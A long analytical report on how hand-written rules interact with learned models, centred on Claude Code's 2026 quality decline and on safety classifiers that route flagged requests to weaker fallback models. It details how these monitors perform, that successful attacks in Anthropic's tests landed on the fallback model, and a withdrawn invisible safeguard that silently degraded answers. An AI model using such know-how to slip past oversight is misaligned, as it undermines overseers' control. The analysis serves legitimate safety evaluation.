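Some users suspected that Anthropic had deliberately weakened Claude to cut costs or free computing power for its unreleased Mythos model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). Anthropic denied making any changes to redirect computing resources. But all three changes were meant to save time or tokens, so users were right to connect the decline with efficiency.

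Anthropic said developers who called the same models directly through its API were unaffected. Willison (2026) therefore blamed the harness rather than the models.

The effort change was the least hidden of the three. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. Internal tests showed that medium effort gave slightly worse results with much less delay, so Anthropic made it the default. Users objected. Anthropic then made the setting more visible, but most people kept the default and got the quality that came with it. The default is now xhigh for Opus 4.7 and high for the other models.

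The savings from adjusting a model's effort setting also depend on the harness. Weinberger and Hozez used the same program to adjust Claude Sonnet 5's effort on the same five tasks in two harnesses. The program cut costs by about 75% in DeepSeek Harness, which requested heavy reasoning by default, but by only about 19% in Claude Code.

### The length limit

Anthropic starts adapting Claude Code to a new model several weeks before release. It found that Opus 4.7 was wordier than its predecessor, which helped on hard problems but used more output tokens. The company tried to reduce the wordiness through training, prompting and changes to the interface. One added prompt instruction was to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and final responses to 100 words. Final responses could be longer if the task required more detail, but the 25-word limit had no such exception. InfoQ (2026) left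 the exception for final responses out of its report.

Barbaste and colleagues found explicit demands for brevity in the prompts of nine of the eleven agents. OpenCode, for example, asks most models for fewer than four lines but gives no number in its prompt for Claude models. In a circulated snapshot of Claude Code's source, the 25- and 100-word limits applied only to versions for Anthropic's staff, as part of an experiment. That experiment was either the internal testing before April 16 or a later trial of the same idea, depending on the snapshot's age.

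While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, using more evaluations than before. On one evaluation, the length limit lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%.

This evidence is moderate. Anthropic did not name the evaluation, give the number of tasks or specify whether 3% meant percentage points. Anyone who tests many lines on many evaluations will also find some drops by chance. A similar drop in two models makes chance less likely, and removing the line was sensible either way because it had little downside.

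The limit lowered scores by about the same amount with both models, so in the two-by-two sense it hardly interacted with the change of model, even though Anthropic had written it to address a habit of Opus 4.7. The postmortem also says that the limit hurt quality "in combination with other prompt changes", but does not describe those changes. The more important interaction may therefore have been between lines of the prompt.

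A length limit might affect other models differently, because some follow such limits less often, and a model that ignores a harmful limit avoids the harm. In one *OctoBench* (2026) test, the system prompt set a 300-word limit while the user asked for as much detail as possible. Gemini 3 Pro kept to the limit in 67% of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 in 50%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 33%, and two MiniMax models never did.

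Small losses are hard to detect. Suppose an agent solves 70% of 500 tasks. The standard error of the difference between two independent runs is

√(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.029,

or 2.9 percentage points, so a true drop of 3 points is about as large as the random variation. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take 4,200 tasks. Comparing both prompts on the same tasks removes some of the noise. But a larger sample does not help if the tasks are of the wrong kind. The limit passed a narrower set of evaluations and failed one in a wider set, so the narrower set probably contained too few of the tasks that suffer from brevity.

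### How brevity can cost accuracy

A language model writes one token at a time, does a limited amount of computation for each, and bases each new token on everything before it, including its own output. To multiply 37 by 48, it can write "37 × 50 = 1,850, minus 74" and then subtract. If it has to answer at once, it must do all the computation before writing the first digit. Written steps therefore give the model both more computation and a place to keep intermediate results.

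A coding agent can use the text between tool calls to explain why a test failed or which other files a change will affect. A 25-word limit leaves room for little more than the next action. The text also stays in the conversation, so a shorter note gives the model less information to use in later turns.

This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Claude models also reason in separate "thinking" blocks, which the limit did not mention. Opus 4.7 decides at each step whether to think, so visible text may matter most at steps without thinking. The model may instead have treated the limit as a general request to work quickly. Anthropic's guide warns that asking Opus 4.7 to respond quickly may reduce accuracy on harder steps.

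The same guide describes Opus 4.7 as less wordy by default than Opus 4.6, which contradicts the postmortem. Anthropic's launch post attributes part of Opus 4.7's higher token use to more thinking at high effort levels. If most of the extra tokens were thinking, a limit on visible text would have saved few of them.

Experiments with other models show that brevity can hurt or help. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), Phi-4-reasoning normally used about 6,000 tokens, and capping it at 1,024 lowered its accuracy from 72% to 53%. However, a cap cuts a model off, whereas a model told to be brief can plan a shorter answer.

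*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) reports the opposite effect. Asking large models for brief answers raised their accuracy by 26 percentage points on 115 problems, apparently because long answers gave them more chances to make mistakes. But Hakim had selected these problems because large models did worse on them than small ones. The models also gave the same answer whenever the prompt was the same, so almost any new wording might have corrected some of their errors. Brevity did not close the gap between large and small models on questions that required combining several sentences of a passage.

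Weinberger and Hozez tested an instruction to work efficiently, make the smallest sufficient change and stop once the tests passed. The instruction did no measurable harm on well-specified coding tasks. But on an ambiguous task, three of five runs with it failed hidden tests because the agent had not opened a file containing the requirements, while none of the five runs without it failed. Even if the instruction had no effect, all three failures would fall in the same group one time in six. An instruction to develop several approaches multiplied reasoning by 2.4 to 7.4 without improving the success rate, which was 95.2% with the instruction and 96.5% without it.

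### The context-clearing bug

Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the reason for each edit stays available to the model. To save money, Anthropic also caches recent input, storing it in a form that costs less to reuse. After a long pause, the cache no longer holds the conversation, and the system must process all of it again. The March 26 change was meant to reduce that cost by clearing old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour.

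Because of a bug, Claude Code cleared all but the latest block of the model's reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn disappeared. The model carried on without a record of why it had chosen its actions. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The clearing also made the cache useless, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner.

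The bug got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and daily use by staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One, which ran only inside Anthropic, tested message queues on the server. The other changed how the program displayed thinking and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

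This was an ordinary programming error in a hand-written rule, but the damage from lost reasoning depends on the model. Weinberger and Hozez connected six models to Claude Code through translation software that did not send earlier reasoning back. Three worked normally, but the other three returned empty replies after using a tool, which looked like a failure of the models.

A test could have caught the bug by setting the clock forward an hour, sending several messages and checking which reasoning blocks each request contained. No one would have had to judge the quality of any answer.

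### Anthropic's remedies

Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep measuring the effect of individual lines. It built tools that make prompt changes easier to review. It added longer trial periods and gradual releases for any change that might reduce the model's intelligence. It also reset subscribers' usage limits.

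New guidance requires developers to restrict a model-specific instruction to the model it targets. This would have spared users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 from the length limit, but not users of Opus 4.7, which also scored lower.

More Anthropic staff will use the exact public version of Claude Code, which removes differences such as the internal queue experiment. Using the public version would not have been enough to expose the context bug, because the display change hid it there too. Anthropic is also improving its automated code reviewer. When the company reran the reviewer on the faulty change with all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic did not report how many false alarms such reviews produce.

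### Contradictions in the prompt

Two months before the length limit, Claude Code's prompt contained instructions that clashed. *Arbiter* (Mason, 2026) analysed the February 2026 prompts of three coding agents. Mason divided Claude Code's 1,490-line prompt into 56 blocks, labelled each as a command, prohibition, guidance or information, and recorded its topic. Mason then used five rules to find pairs of blocks that might interfere, such as a command and a prohibition about the same tool.

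| Type of interference | Number found |
|---|---|
| Direct contradiction | 4 |
| Overlapping instructions in different words | 13 |
| Unclear priority | 2 |
| Undeclared dependency | 2 |

All four contradictions concerned TodoWrite, a tool for keeping task lists. General sections told the model to "ALWAYS" use it, while the instructions for saving changes and proposing them to a project said "NEVER". Mason argues that the model must violate one of these rules. But people usually read a specific rule as an exception to a general one, and a model may do the same.

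*Arbiter* also had language models explore the prompts freely, each continuing where the last had stopped, which produced 152 findings. One was that the prompt for Google's Gemini CLI required an explanation before every tool call but also fewer than three lines of output, which is impossible in a task with many calls.

In October 2026, after an outside review, Mason corrected three statements about this exploration:

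- Only the Claude Code analysis had continued until three models in a row declined to go on. The other two had stopped at the first refusal.
- Nobody had recorded a human verdict on each finding, and the models could not have confirmed one another's findings, because their instructions told them not to repeat any.
- The claim that different models discover different kinds of flaw became a hypothesis, since the same instruction could have produced the differences.

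The corrections leave the 21 patterns in the table unchanged, but these rest on one person's judgement, which no second labeller has checked. *Arbiter* also examined only the text of the prompts and did not measure whether any contradiction changed what an agent did.

### Removing instructions at run time

*Imperative Interference* (Mason, 2026) measured how well models followed 22 of the 56 blocks, those that could be removed without breaking the tools or security policy. Mason wrote one test message for each block, gave it to a model three times, and scored how well the model followed the instruction, from 0 to 1. Four models received the prompt in English, Mandarin, French and Spanish, but the test messages were always in English.

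In one test of the TodoWrite exception, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 1.00 with the English prompt, so it apparently resolved the contradiction as a person would. Gemini Flash 2.0 scored 0.00 with the same prompt. With the Mandarin prompt the scores reversed, which would be the largest possible interaction between wording and model. But in a later experiment in the same paper, Gemini scored 0.00 in every language, so its Mandarin score of 1.00 was not replicated.

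Mason then removed the blocks one at a time and retested Haiku. In English, every removal lowered average compliance. Removing the rule against time estimates lowered it by 0.140, from 0.853. If that average covers all 22 tests, the test for that rule can account for a drop of at most 1/22, or 0.045, so the model must also have followed other instructions less well. In Spanish, most removals raised compliance. Removing pairs of blocks changed the average by −0.116 in English and +0.010 in Spanish. After Mason rewrote three Spanish commands as statements of fact, the Spanish change from removing pairs became −0.055.

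Mason's data support the conclusion that the effect of one instruction can depend on the others and on their wording. This is weaker than Mason's own conclusion that commands carry a different social force in different languages. Gemini Flash translated the prompts, and no native speaker checked the translations. The Spanish figure of +0.010 is close to zero, and the removal experiments tested only Haiku. Models also judged some of their own answers, in 7 of the 22 tests according to the main text but 18 according to a table caption.

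The English results also point to a limit of Anthropic's method. If removing one rule weakens compliance with others, a drop in score after a removal does not show which instruction the task needed. However, neither of Mason's papers measured success on programming tasks, which is different from compliance.

### Instruction files in repositories

Many software projects include a file of standing instructions for coding agents, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. The model receives this file with every task, as it does a system prompt. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues tested such files in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) with Claude Code, Qwen Code and two models in OpenAI's Codex. They used 300 tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite and 138 new ones from 12 projects whose developers had written instruction files. Each agent attempted each task once per condition.

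| Instruction file | Average change in tasks solved | Average change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written, SWE-bench Lite | −0.5 points | +20% |
| Model-written, new tasks | −2 points | +23% |
| Developer-written, new tasks | +2.4 points | Up to +19% |

None of the changes in tasks solved was statistically significant, although developer-written files did significantly better than model-written ones. *Arbiter* cites this study as showing that model-written files reduce success, but these figures do not establish that.

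The agents did follow the files. They used the package manager uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains the higher cost. Gloaguen and colleagues then removed one category of instruction at a time from the model-written files and reran GPT-5.2. Removing the section on testing cut the cost by 21% on the new tasks and 16% on SWE-bench Lite. No removal changed accuracy significantly.

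When the researchers deleted all other documentation from the projects, the model-written files raised success by 2.7 points on average. The value of an instruction therefore depends on what else the agent can read.

Like the postmortem, these results indicate that standing instructions change how an agent works even when its success rate hardly moves. They neither confirm nor contradict the 3% drop. The success rates for single agents had standard errors of about 3 to 4 points, so a drop of that size could easily have gone unnoticed.

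Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, also found no measurable effect on correctness in 288 runs with Claude Code and Codex. But the study had only 17 tasks, and Khatri estimates that it would have missed even a 30-point effect 43% of the time. Detecting a 10-point effect reliably would take 120 to 200 tasks. The clearest change was again in behaviour. One project's file included a warning that its full test suite took more than 20 minutes. With that warning in its prompt, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per task instead of 3.7.

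The wording of an instruction also affects compliance, though more for some models than others. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) reports that Claude Code with Opus 5 complied with 78% of direct instructions but only 64% of conditional ones. Qwen3-Coder-Next complied with less than 1.5% of instructions, regardless of wording.

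## Fable 5 and Codex, 2026: safety classifiers that switch the model

Some safeguards introduced in 2026 change which model answers, sometimes in the middle of a conversation. A learned classifier flags a request as possibly dangerous, and a hand-written routing rule sends it to a less capable model or blocks it. OpenAI built such a system for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February, with GPT-5.2 as the fallback. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June with a similar system, which used Claude Opus 4.8 as the fallback. Both systems also flagged harmless work, so some people who had chosen the stronger model got answers from the weaker one.

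### From a flag to a different model

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a two-tier monitor. A fast classifier first detects whether a prompt or an answer concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model places the text in a taxonomy that OpenAI wrote. The taxonomy separates harmful actions, such as stealing credentials, from "dual-use" work, which can serve defenders as well as attackers. Dual-use work is further divided into low and high risk. OpenAI routes some of the high-risk traffic to a less capable model, which Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, identifies as GPT-5.2, citing OpenAI's documentation.

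*Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that Anthropic uses classifiers to check every request to Fable 5 for offensive cybersecurity, biology and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. When a classifier flags a request, the system can rerun it on Opus 4.8. Developers who call Fable 5 from their own software must ask for this fallback in every call, or a flagged request returns a refusal. Once a conversation has switched, its later turns also go to Opus 4.8.

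The classifiers are learned, and the routing after a flag appears to be hand-written. Anthropic's classifiers also depend indirectly on written rules. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff write a "constitution" that separates allowed from restricted content, then train the classifier on data they develop from it. A new rule in the constitution therefore has no effect until Anthropic retrains the classifier, which may learn the rule only approximately.

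### Why the companies chose broad classifiers

The purpose of a request is rarely clear from the request itself. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a developer who plans to fix the code or from someone who plans to attack it. In biology, where the same difficulty arises, Anthropic points out that producing a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen, and that scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic parts of snake venom.

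The companies were also cautious about the models themselves. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached its "High" level of cybersecurity capability, but could not rule it out. Anthropic's assessments indicated that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Anthropic launched it with almost all biology questions blocked, because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

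The best threshold for the classifier depends on what the routing rule does with flagged requests. Missing a dangerous request is much worse than flagging a harmless one, so the threshold should be low, just as a similar imbalance favoured waiting after Cruise's collision. Flagging is better when the probability of danger exceeds F / (F + M), where F is the harm from a needless flag and M is the harm from missing a dangerous request. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a needless block, the system should block any request with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous. Switching to a weaker model harms an innocent user less than a block does. If it does a fifth of the harm and stops dangerous requests equally well, the best threshold falls to about 1 in 50,000.

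OpenAI's test results reflect this preference for catching as much as possible:

| Part of the monitor | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Fast topic classifier | Over 90% | Not reported |
| Reasoning model, users' prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| Reasoning model, the model's responses | 88.8% | 24.1% |

About three in four of the responses that the reasoning model flagged belonged to neither restricted category. But OpenAI chose hard examples for this test, including borderline cases and ones that an earlier version had missed, so the figures do not measure the error rate in everyday use.

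A classifier can also have low precision while making few errors per request. Suppose 100 of a million requests are dangerous, and a classifier catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 0.05% of the others. It produces about 500 false positives, so its precision is only about 15%, even though an honest user is wrongly flagged once in 2,000 requests. OpenAI notes that false positives also give reviewers more cases to examine and can delay the detection of real attackers.

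### Harmless work that the classifiers flagged

On February 12, 2026, a week after OpenAI introduced GPT-5.3-Codex, a paying user complained on the forum Hacker News that Codex had become slower that afternoon and felt different. The post, *Ask HN* (2026), includes a log entry showing that GPT-5.2 had answered in a session meant for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had apparently flagged some users by mistake because of a bug, which it then fixed. But the user later reported that the switching had returned, even after they had verified their identity with OpenAI. The log records a switch for one answer, but not what triggered it or how many other people the bug affected.

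According to Vaughan, by April Codex displayed a notice when it rerouted a request, and users were still reporting false positives. One was doing routine user-interface work, and another was preparing a machine-learning model for a competition. These reports show that errors occurred in ordinary programming, but not how often.

Anthropic knew that Fable 5's safety classifiers would produce many false positives at first, and the early ones triggered even on everyday questions about symptoms or lab results. In July, after a US export ban on the model had ended, some users were convinced that Anthropic had made it less intelligent. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, by the blogger paddo (2026), reports that an outside benchmarking group found within a day that the model's weights had not changed, but a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

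### The August biology update

On August 7, Anthropic released a new biology classifier for Fable 5. In the company's tests, it reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across Anthropic's products. Everyday health questions, biology lessons and some clinical tasks now reached Fable 5 much more often. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered the fallback, and Anthropic said that professional biologists and drug developers therefore could not yet use the model for their work.

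Anthropic did not publish the share of all requests that fell back before or after the update, or the number of harmful requests that the new classifier missed. It said only that the classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. The 85% reduction could come from better separation of harmful and harmless requests, a more permissive boundary, or both. Anthropic had rewritten the constitution to exempt more harmless uses and retrained the classifier on new data, and the published figure measures the combined effect of these changes, as in Uber's replay and Cruise's recall.

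Another change had made the remaining false positives less harmful. Flagged requests now went to Opus 5, which was newer than Opus 4.8 and, according to Anthropic, better. The harm from a wrong flag depends on how much worse the fallback model is at the task, so upgrading the fallback can help users even if the classifier makes just as many mistakes.

### What a benchmark measures

In a hypothetical example, a strong model solves 90 of 100 harmless tasks, and its fallback solves 70 of those 90. A classifier wrongly flags ten of the 100 tasks and sends them to the fallback. The system scores 90 if the fallback can solve those ten, but 80 if only the strong model can. The two models' scores and the classifier's error rate are the same in both cases, so no one can calculate the system's score from them alone.

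The score also depends on the developer's code. If a benchmark program does not request the fallback, all ten flagged tasks end in refusals and the score is 80 in either case. A published score could therefore measure the strong model without safeguards, the system with its fallback, or the system with refusals.

When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. paddo reports that Anthropic, in a footnote to its own table, attributed the gap to cybersecurity safeguards. Because the two models share the same weights, comparing them works like an ablation of the safeguards. paddo thinks the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity, which would mean that false positives caused the gap. A benchmark with less technical tasks would probably show a smaller gap.

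The fallback can affect security as well as quality. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's attack tests of the new system took place on the fallback model. Testing only the stronger model would have made the product look safer than it was.

OpenAI's tests leave similar gaps. The company tested its fast classifier on text resembling normal traffic and its reasoning model on hard cases. Multiplying their recall on prompts (0.90 × 0.778, or 70%) does not give the recall of the whole monitor, because the figures come from different data and the two parts may miss the same requests. OpenAI's test teams also attacked the reasoning model in combination with earlier models, up to GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI expected the newer model to make little difference, which is plausible but is an assumption about how the parts interact. The UK AI Security Institute tested a version with the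 monitor switched on, but it measured resistance to misuse and not how much honest work the monitor disrupted.

A switch can also leave a model with instructions written for another model. Developers who handle the fallback themselves get a discount on the repeated input only if they send Opus 4.8 exactly the same system prompt, messages and tools. If they tuned the system prompt for Fable 5, reusing it creates the kind of mismatch that Anthropic's new guidance for Claude Code is meant to prevent.

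### A small error rate in a long session

One coding task can produce hundreds of requests to the model while the user types nothing. If each harmless request has a probability p of a false flag, and the flags are independent, the chance of at least one flag in n requests is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With an illustrative rate of 0.05% and 200 requests, this gives 1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. The last column shows a rate 85% lower.

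| Requests in the session | Chance of a flag at 0.05% per request | Chance of a flag at 0.0075% per request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.0075% |
| 20 | 1.0% | 0.15% |
| 200 | 9.5% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 39.4% | 7.2% |

Testing the classifier on single questions would estimate the first row. An engineer who saw an error rate of 1 in 2,000 might reasonably approve the classifier for a chatbot, where people often ask only a few questions, and then find that it interrupts nearly one in ten long agent sessions.

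The routing rule adds to the effect. If a session stays on the weaker model after its first flag, that model answers about 4.9% of all requests in sessions of 200. With the same classifier, it would answer only 0.05% if each flag affected a single request.

### Why flags cluster

The calculation assumes that requests are independent, which is unrealistic because a passage that triggered a classifier once usually stays in the conversation and can trigger it again at the next request. Bricken and colleagues warn developers that resubmitting a refused request to the same model will produce another refusal. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a help page for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, says the classifiers examine everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memories. A single document can therefore trigger the classifiers throughout a session,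 even if the user never typed anything suspicious.

Sessions also differ in subject, and a cybersecurity classifier is far more likely to make errors when someone is writing login software than when someone is formatting a recipe site. Suppose the false-flag rate is 5% per request in one session out of 100 and zero in the other 99. The average is still 0.05%. But if each session has 200 requests, almost every session with the 5% rate gets a false flag and none of the others do, so false flags affect about 1% of sessions instead of 9.5%. If the fallback lasts for the rest of the session, the affected users get the weaker model for about 181 of their 200 requests.

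When flags are clustered, the same average rate affects fewer people but makes the system much worse for them. A company can't see this from the average, so it needs to count flags per session and per user, broken down by type of work.

Account-level rules strengthen the clustering. OpenAI keeps a record of flags for each account, and Vaughan describes how repeated flags could make Codex reroute all of a user's requests for a time. According to an OpenAI help page, many recent flags can trigger extra checks on every request to certain GPT-5.6 models, even those unrelated to cybersecurity or biology. Activity in Codex may also affect requests in ChatGPT. These rules make sense against a persistent attacker, who could spread an operation over many requests. But they treat repeated flags as additional evidence, and five flags caused by the same harmless file provide little more evidence than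 one.

### Visible and invisible safeguards

Fable 5 launched with a further safeguard against requests about developing the most advanced language models. Anthropic's system card stated that the safeguard would "limit effectiveness" on such requests without notifying the user. The company reversed this policy after an outcry. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's apology for having made "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as those about cybersecurity and biology already did.

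Anthropic had favoured the invisible version, saying that it could target such a safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives. People can probe a safeguard when they see it act, so a visible one has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. By this argument, the invisible safeguard interrupted most users less often than a broader, visible one would have.

However, each false positive would have done more damage. Without a notice, a user might take a deliberately weakened answer for the model's best effort instead of trying another model or complaining, and a researcher could draw a wrong conclusion from it. Anthropic would also have had more trouble finding its mistakes, because users cannot report a flag they do not know about. Operators of fraud filters similarly have trouble learning whether a blocked payment was legitimate.

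Later developments favour making the safeguard visible. By September 2026, even with the safeguard visible to users, Anthropic listed frontier-model development among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates, though it did not publish the rates. Willison welcomed the reversal but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely.

Software does not always receive the notice that people see when the model switches. If a classifier blocks a streamed answer before its first word, the stream starts with Opus 4.8's response and has no marker of the switch, though the usage record at the end identifies the model. Bricken and colleagues warn that statistics based on the requested model will be wrong whenever a fallback occurs. A company comparing models this way would attribute Opus 4.8's fallback answers to Fable 5, including any errors.

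### The routes in late 2026

Anthropic has extended the arrangement to its Opus models, with a different route for each combination of model and subject:

| Model requested | Cybersecurity | Biology | Frontier-model development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Invisible limit, then Opus 4.8 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback | No fallback |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |

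The differences follow from the models' capabilities. Anthropic considered Opus 5 safe enough to answer biology questions without a fallback, and used it as Fable 5's substitute. Opus 5.5 was more capable, so it received classifiers similar to Fable 5's. A rule that routes requests to a fallback model works only if that model is less dangerous than the one it replaces, so the company has to recheck this whenever it changes either model.

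Anthropic now labels each answer with the model that wrote it. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged conversation pauses until they edit the message or choose another model. Anthropic blocks requests that try to extract the model's reasoning rather than sending them to another model.

For certain GPT-5.6 models in Codex, OpenAI has replaced automatic switching with a delay. While an additional check runs, the user can wait or retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model. If the check clears the answer, a false positive delays it but doesn't lower its quality.

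Developers who build products on OpenAI's models face a harsher rule. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* documentation, which covers GPT-6 Cyber, warns that suspicious activity above certain thresholds can lead to a temporary loss of access, and that legitimate security work may occasionally trigger it. If the developer has not given each end user a separate identifier, OpenAI may suspend the entire organisation, so one person's false positives can cut off everyone else who uses the product.

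## What the cases share and which tests expose such interactions

The table compares the main incidents, and adds one experiment in which researchers planned the comparison in advance.

| Case | Rule | What it relied on | Assumption that failed | What had been tested | How the fault came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Discard an object's history when its label changes | Object labels | Labels settle early | The software, on roads and in simulation | Fatal crash |
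| Cruise, 2023 | Pull over after a side impact | Estimated point of impact | The estimate is right even with blocked sensors | Over five million miles of driving | Crash with a pedestrian |
| Waymo, 2025 | Wait for remote staff when a dark signal is in doubt | Requests for help | Requests are rare and independent | Smaller outages | Citywide blackout |
| Drone filter, 2024 | Correct unsafe actions during training | The controller's proposed actions | The controller can fly without the filter | All four combinations | Planned experiment |
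| Cloudflare, 2025 | Block visitors with low scores | Bot scores from 1 to 99 | Every low number is a real score | Not disclosed | Outage with the same cause |
| Stripe, 2014 | Block payments above a threshold | Fraud scores | Allowed payments can stand for all payments in training | The new model, on payments the old filter had allowed | Worse results after retraining |
| Grok, 2025 | Match the tone of the post | The model's way of imitating posts | The bot receives only current instructions | New models connected to the bot | Offensive public posts |
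| Claude Code, 2026 | Keep text between tool calls to 25 words | The model's written notes | Shorter notes do not lower quality | A narrower set of evaluations | Removal of single prompt lines |
| Codex, 2026 | Send high-risk requests to GPT-5.2 | Classifier flags | Flagged requests are risky | Classifiers, partly on hard examples | A user's log |

Waymo, xAI and Cruise had all tested their complete systems, but not under the conditions in which a rule's assumption was false, so a lack of system tests does not explain most of these failures. To expose such interactions, a team would have to write down what each rule assumes and then test the system with each assumption deliberately made false.

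At Cloudflare and xAI, a recent update disrupted a combination of rules and model that had been working, and at Anthropic the update was the new rule itself. Comparing the system's behaviour before and after each update could have exposed all three faults. This comparison would not have helped Uber or Cruise, where nothing in the public record connects the fault with a recent change. Their software apparently already contained the fault when an unusual event exposed it.

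Some cases are poor examples of a rule–model interaction. Cloudflare's wrongful blocks did not depend on anything the model had learned, and the length limit in Claude Code affected two models equally. Fable 5, which is not in the table, had a routing rule like Codex's, but Anthropic expected many false positives and accepted them. Stripe's case reverses the usual direction, because a model depended on data that a rule had filtered. Of the cases in the table, only the drone experiment has measurements for all four combinations of two models and two rules.

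The last column probably makes testing look worse than it is, since companies seldom publicise faults that they catch before release.

### Better models in a worse system

Controlled experiments can show that improving one part of a system harms the whole. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) studied systems in which one learned model feeds another. They define a "self-defeating improvement" as a replacement that lowers a model's test error but raises the error of a model downstream, even after engineers retrain the downstream model. This condition is stricter than one that only involves swapping a part, because retraining gives the downstream model a chance to adapt.

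Suppose model v estimates distances and model w uses them to detect cars. Let L be the average error of the detections. Wu and colleagues split the gap between the actual system and the best possible detector, w\*, into three parts:

L(w, v) − L(w\*) = [L(w₁, v) − L(w\*)] + [L(w₂, v) − L(w₁, v)] + [L(w, v) − L(w₂, v)].

Here w₁ is the best possible detector that uses v's output, w₂ is the best detector of the type the engineers chose, and w is the detector training produced.

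- **Upstream error**, the first bracket, grows if v improves on things that w does not need. For example, an image model may get better at separating cats from dogs by making all dogs look alike, which ruins it as a source for a model that identifies breeds.
- **Approximation error**, the second, grows if w is too simple to use the better output. A detector that can only separate two groups with a straight line may do worse when more accurate positions require a curve.
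- **Estimation error**, the third, grows if using the better output takes more training examples than w has.

When two upstream models make errors that cancel out, correcting one model can also expose the other's errors. This is a form of the entanglement that Sculley and colleagues described.

The main experiment used KITTI, a standard collection of driving images. One model compared the left and right images from a pair of cameras and estimated disparity, which is how far each point shifts between the two images. A hand-written program converted disparity into a 3D point cloud, and separate models used the point cloud to detect cars and pedestrians. The researchers trained the original disparity model to minimise depth errors and the new one to minimise disparity errors. The new model's average disparity error was 1.21, compared with 1.28 for the original.

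The table gives average precision, a detection score for which higher is better. Each detection task used two designs, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet.

| Detection task | Design | Original disparity model | Improved disparity model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Point-RCNN | 39.9 | 38.8 |
| Cars | Frustum PointNet | 33.6 | 32.8 |
| Pedestrians | Point-RCNN | 34.4 | 27.6 |
| Pedestrians | Frustum PointNet | 43.0 | 43.1 |
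| Pedestrians, trained only on those within 20 metres | Point-RCNN | 30.5 | 34.2 |
| Pedestrians, trained only on those within 20 metres | Frustum PointNet | 44.1 | 46.1 |

Geometry explains the result for cars. Depth equals a constant divided by disparity, so the same disparity error causes a larger depth error for distant objects. If the constant is 400, a disparity of 40 pixels means a depth of 10 metres, and a one-pixel error changes it by about 0.26 metres. At a disparity of 10 pixels, the depth is 40 metres, and a one-pixel error can change it by 4.4 metres. The new model was more accurate within 20 metres but less accurate beyond that, where most of the cars were, so it was better only by a measure that gives little weight to distant objects.

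The pedestrian test covered only people within 20 metres, where the new disparity model was more accurate, yet the upgrade lowered the Point-RCNN score by 6.8 points. Wu and colleagues suspected that noisy data about distant pedestrians had disturbed the detector's training. When they left those pedestrians out of the training data, the same upgrade raised the score by 3.7 points. The upgrade and the choice of training data therefore interacted by about 10.5 points under the two-by-two definition. Even so, the best Point-RCNN score in the table came from the original disparity model with a detector trained on pedestrians at all distances.

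The table has only one figure for each combination, so chance differences between training runs could explain some of the one-point losses on cars. The pedestrian result is stronger because a change in training reversed it, as predicted.

In this experiment, learned models fed other learned models, and the hand-written steps did not change. But upstream error affects rules too. A rule that brakes for obstacles 40 metres away needs accurate distant depths, just as the car detector did. A rule also cannot be retrained, so it stays badly matched to the new model until someone edits it. Estimation error matters less for rules, unless people set the threshold from a small sample. We can reasonably expect similar failures with rules, but the experiment does not measure how often they occur.

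### One instruction with two models

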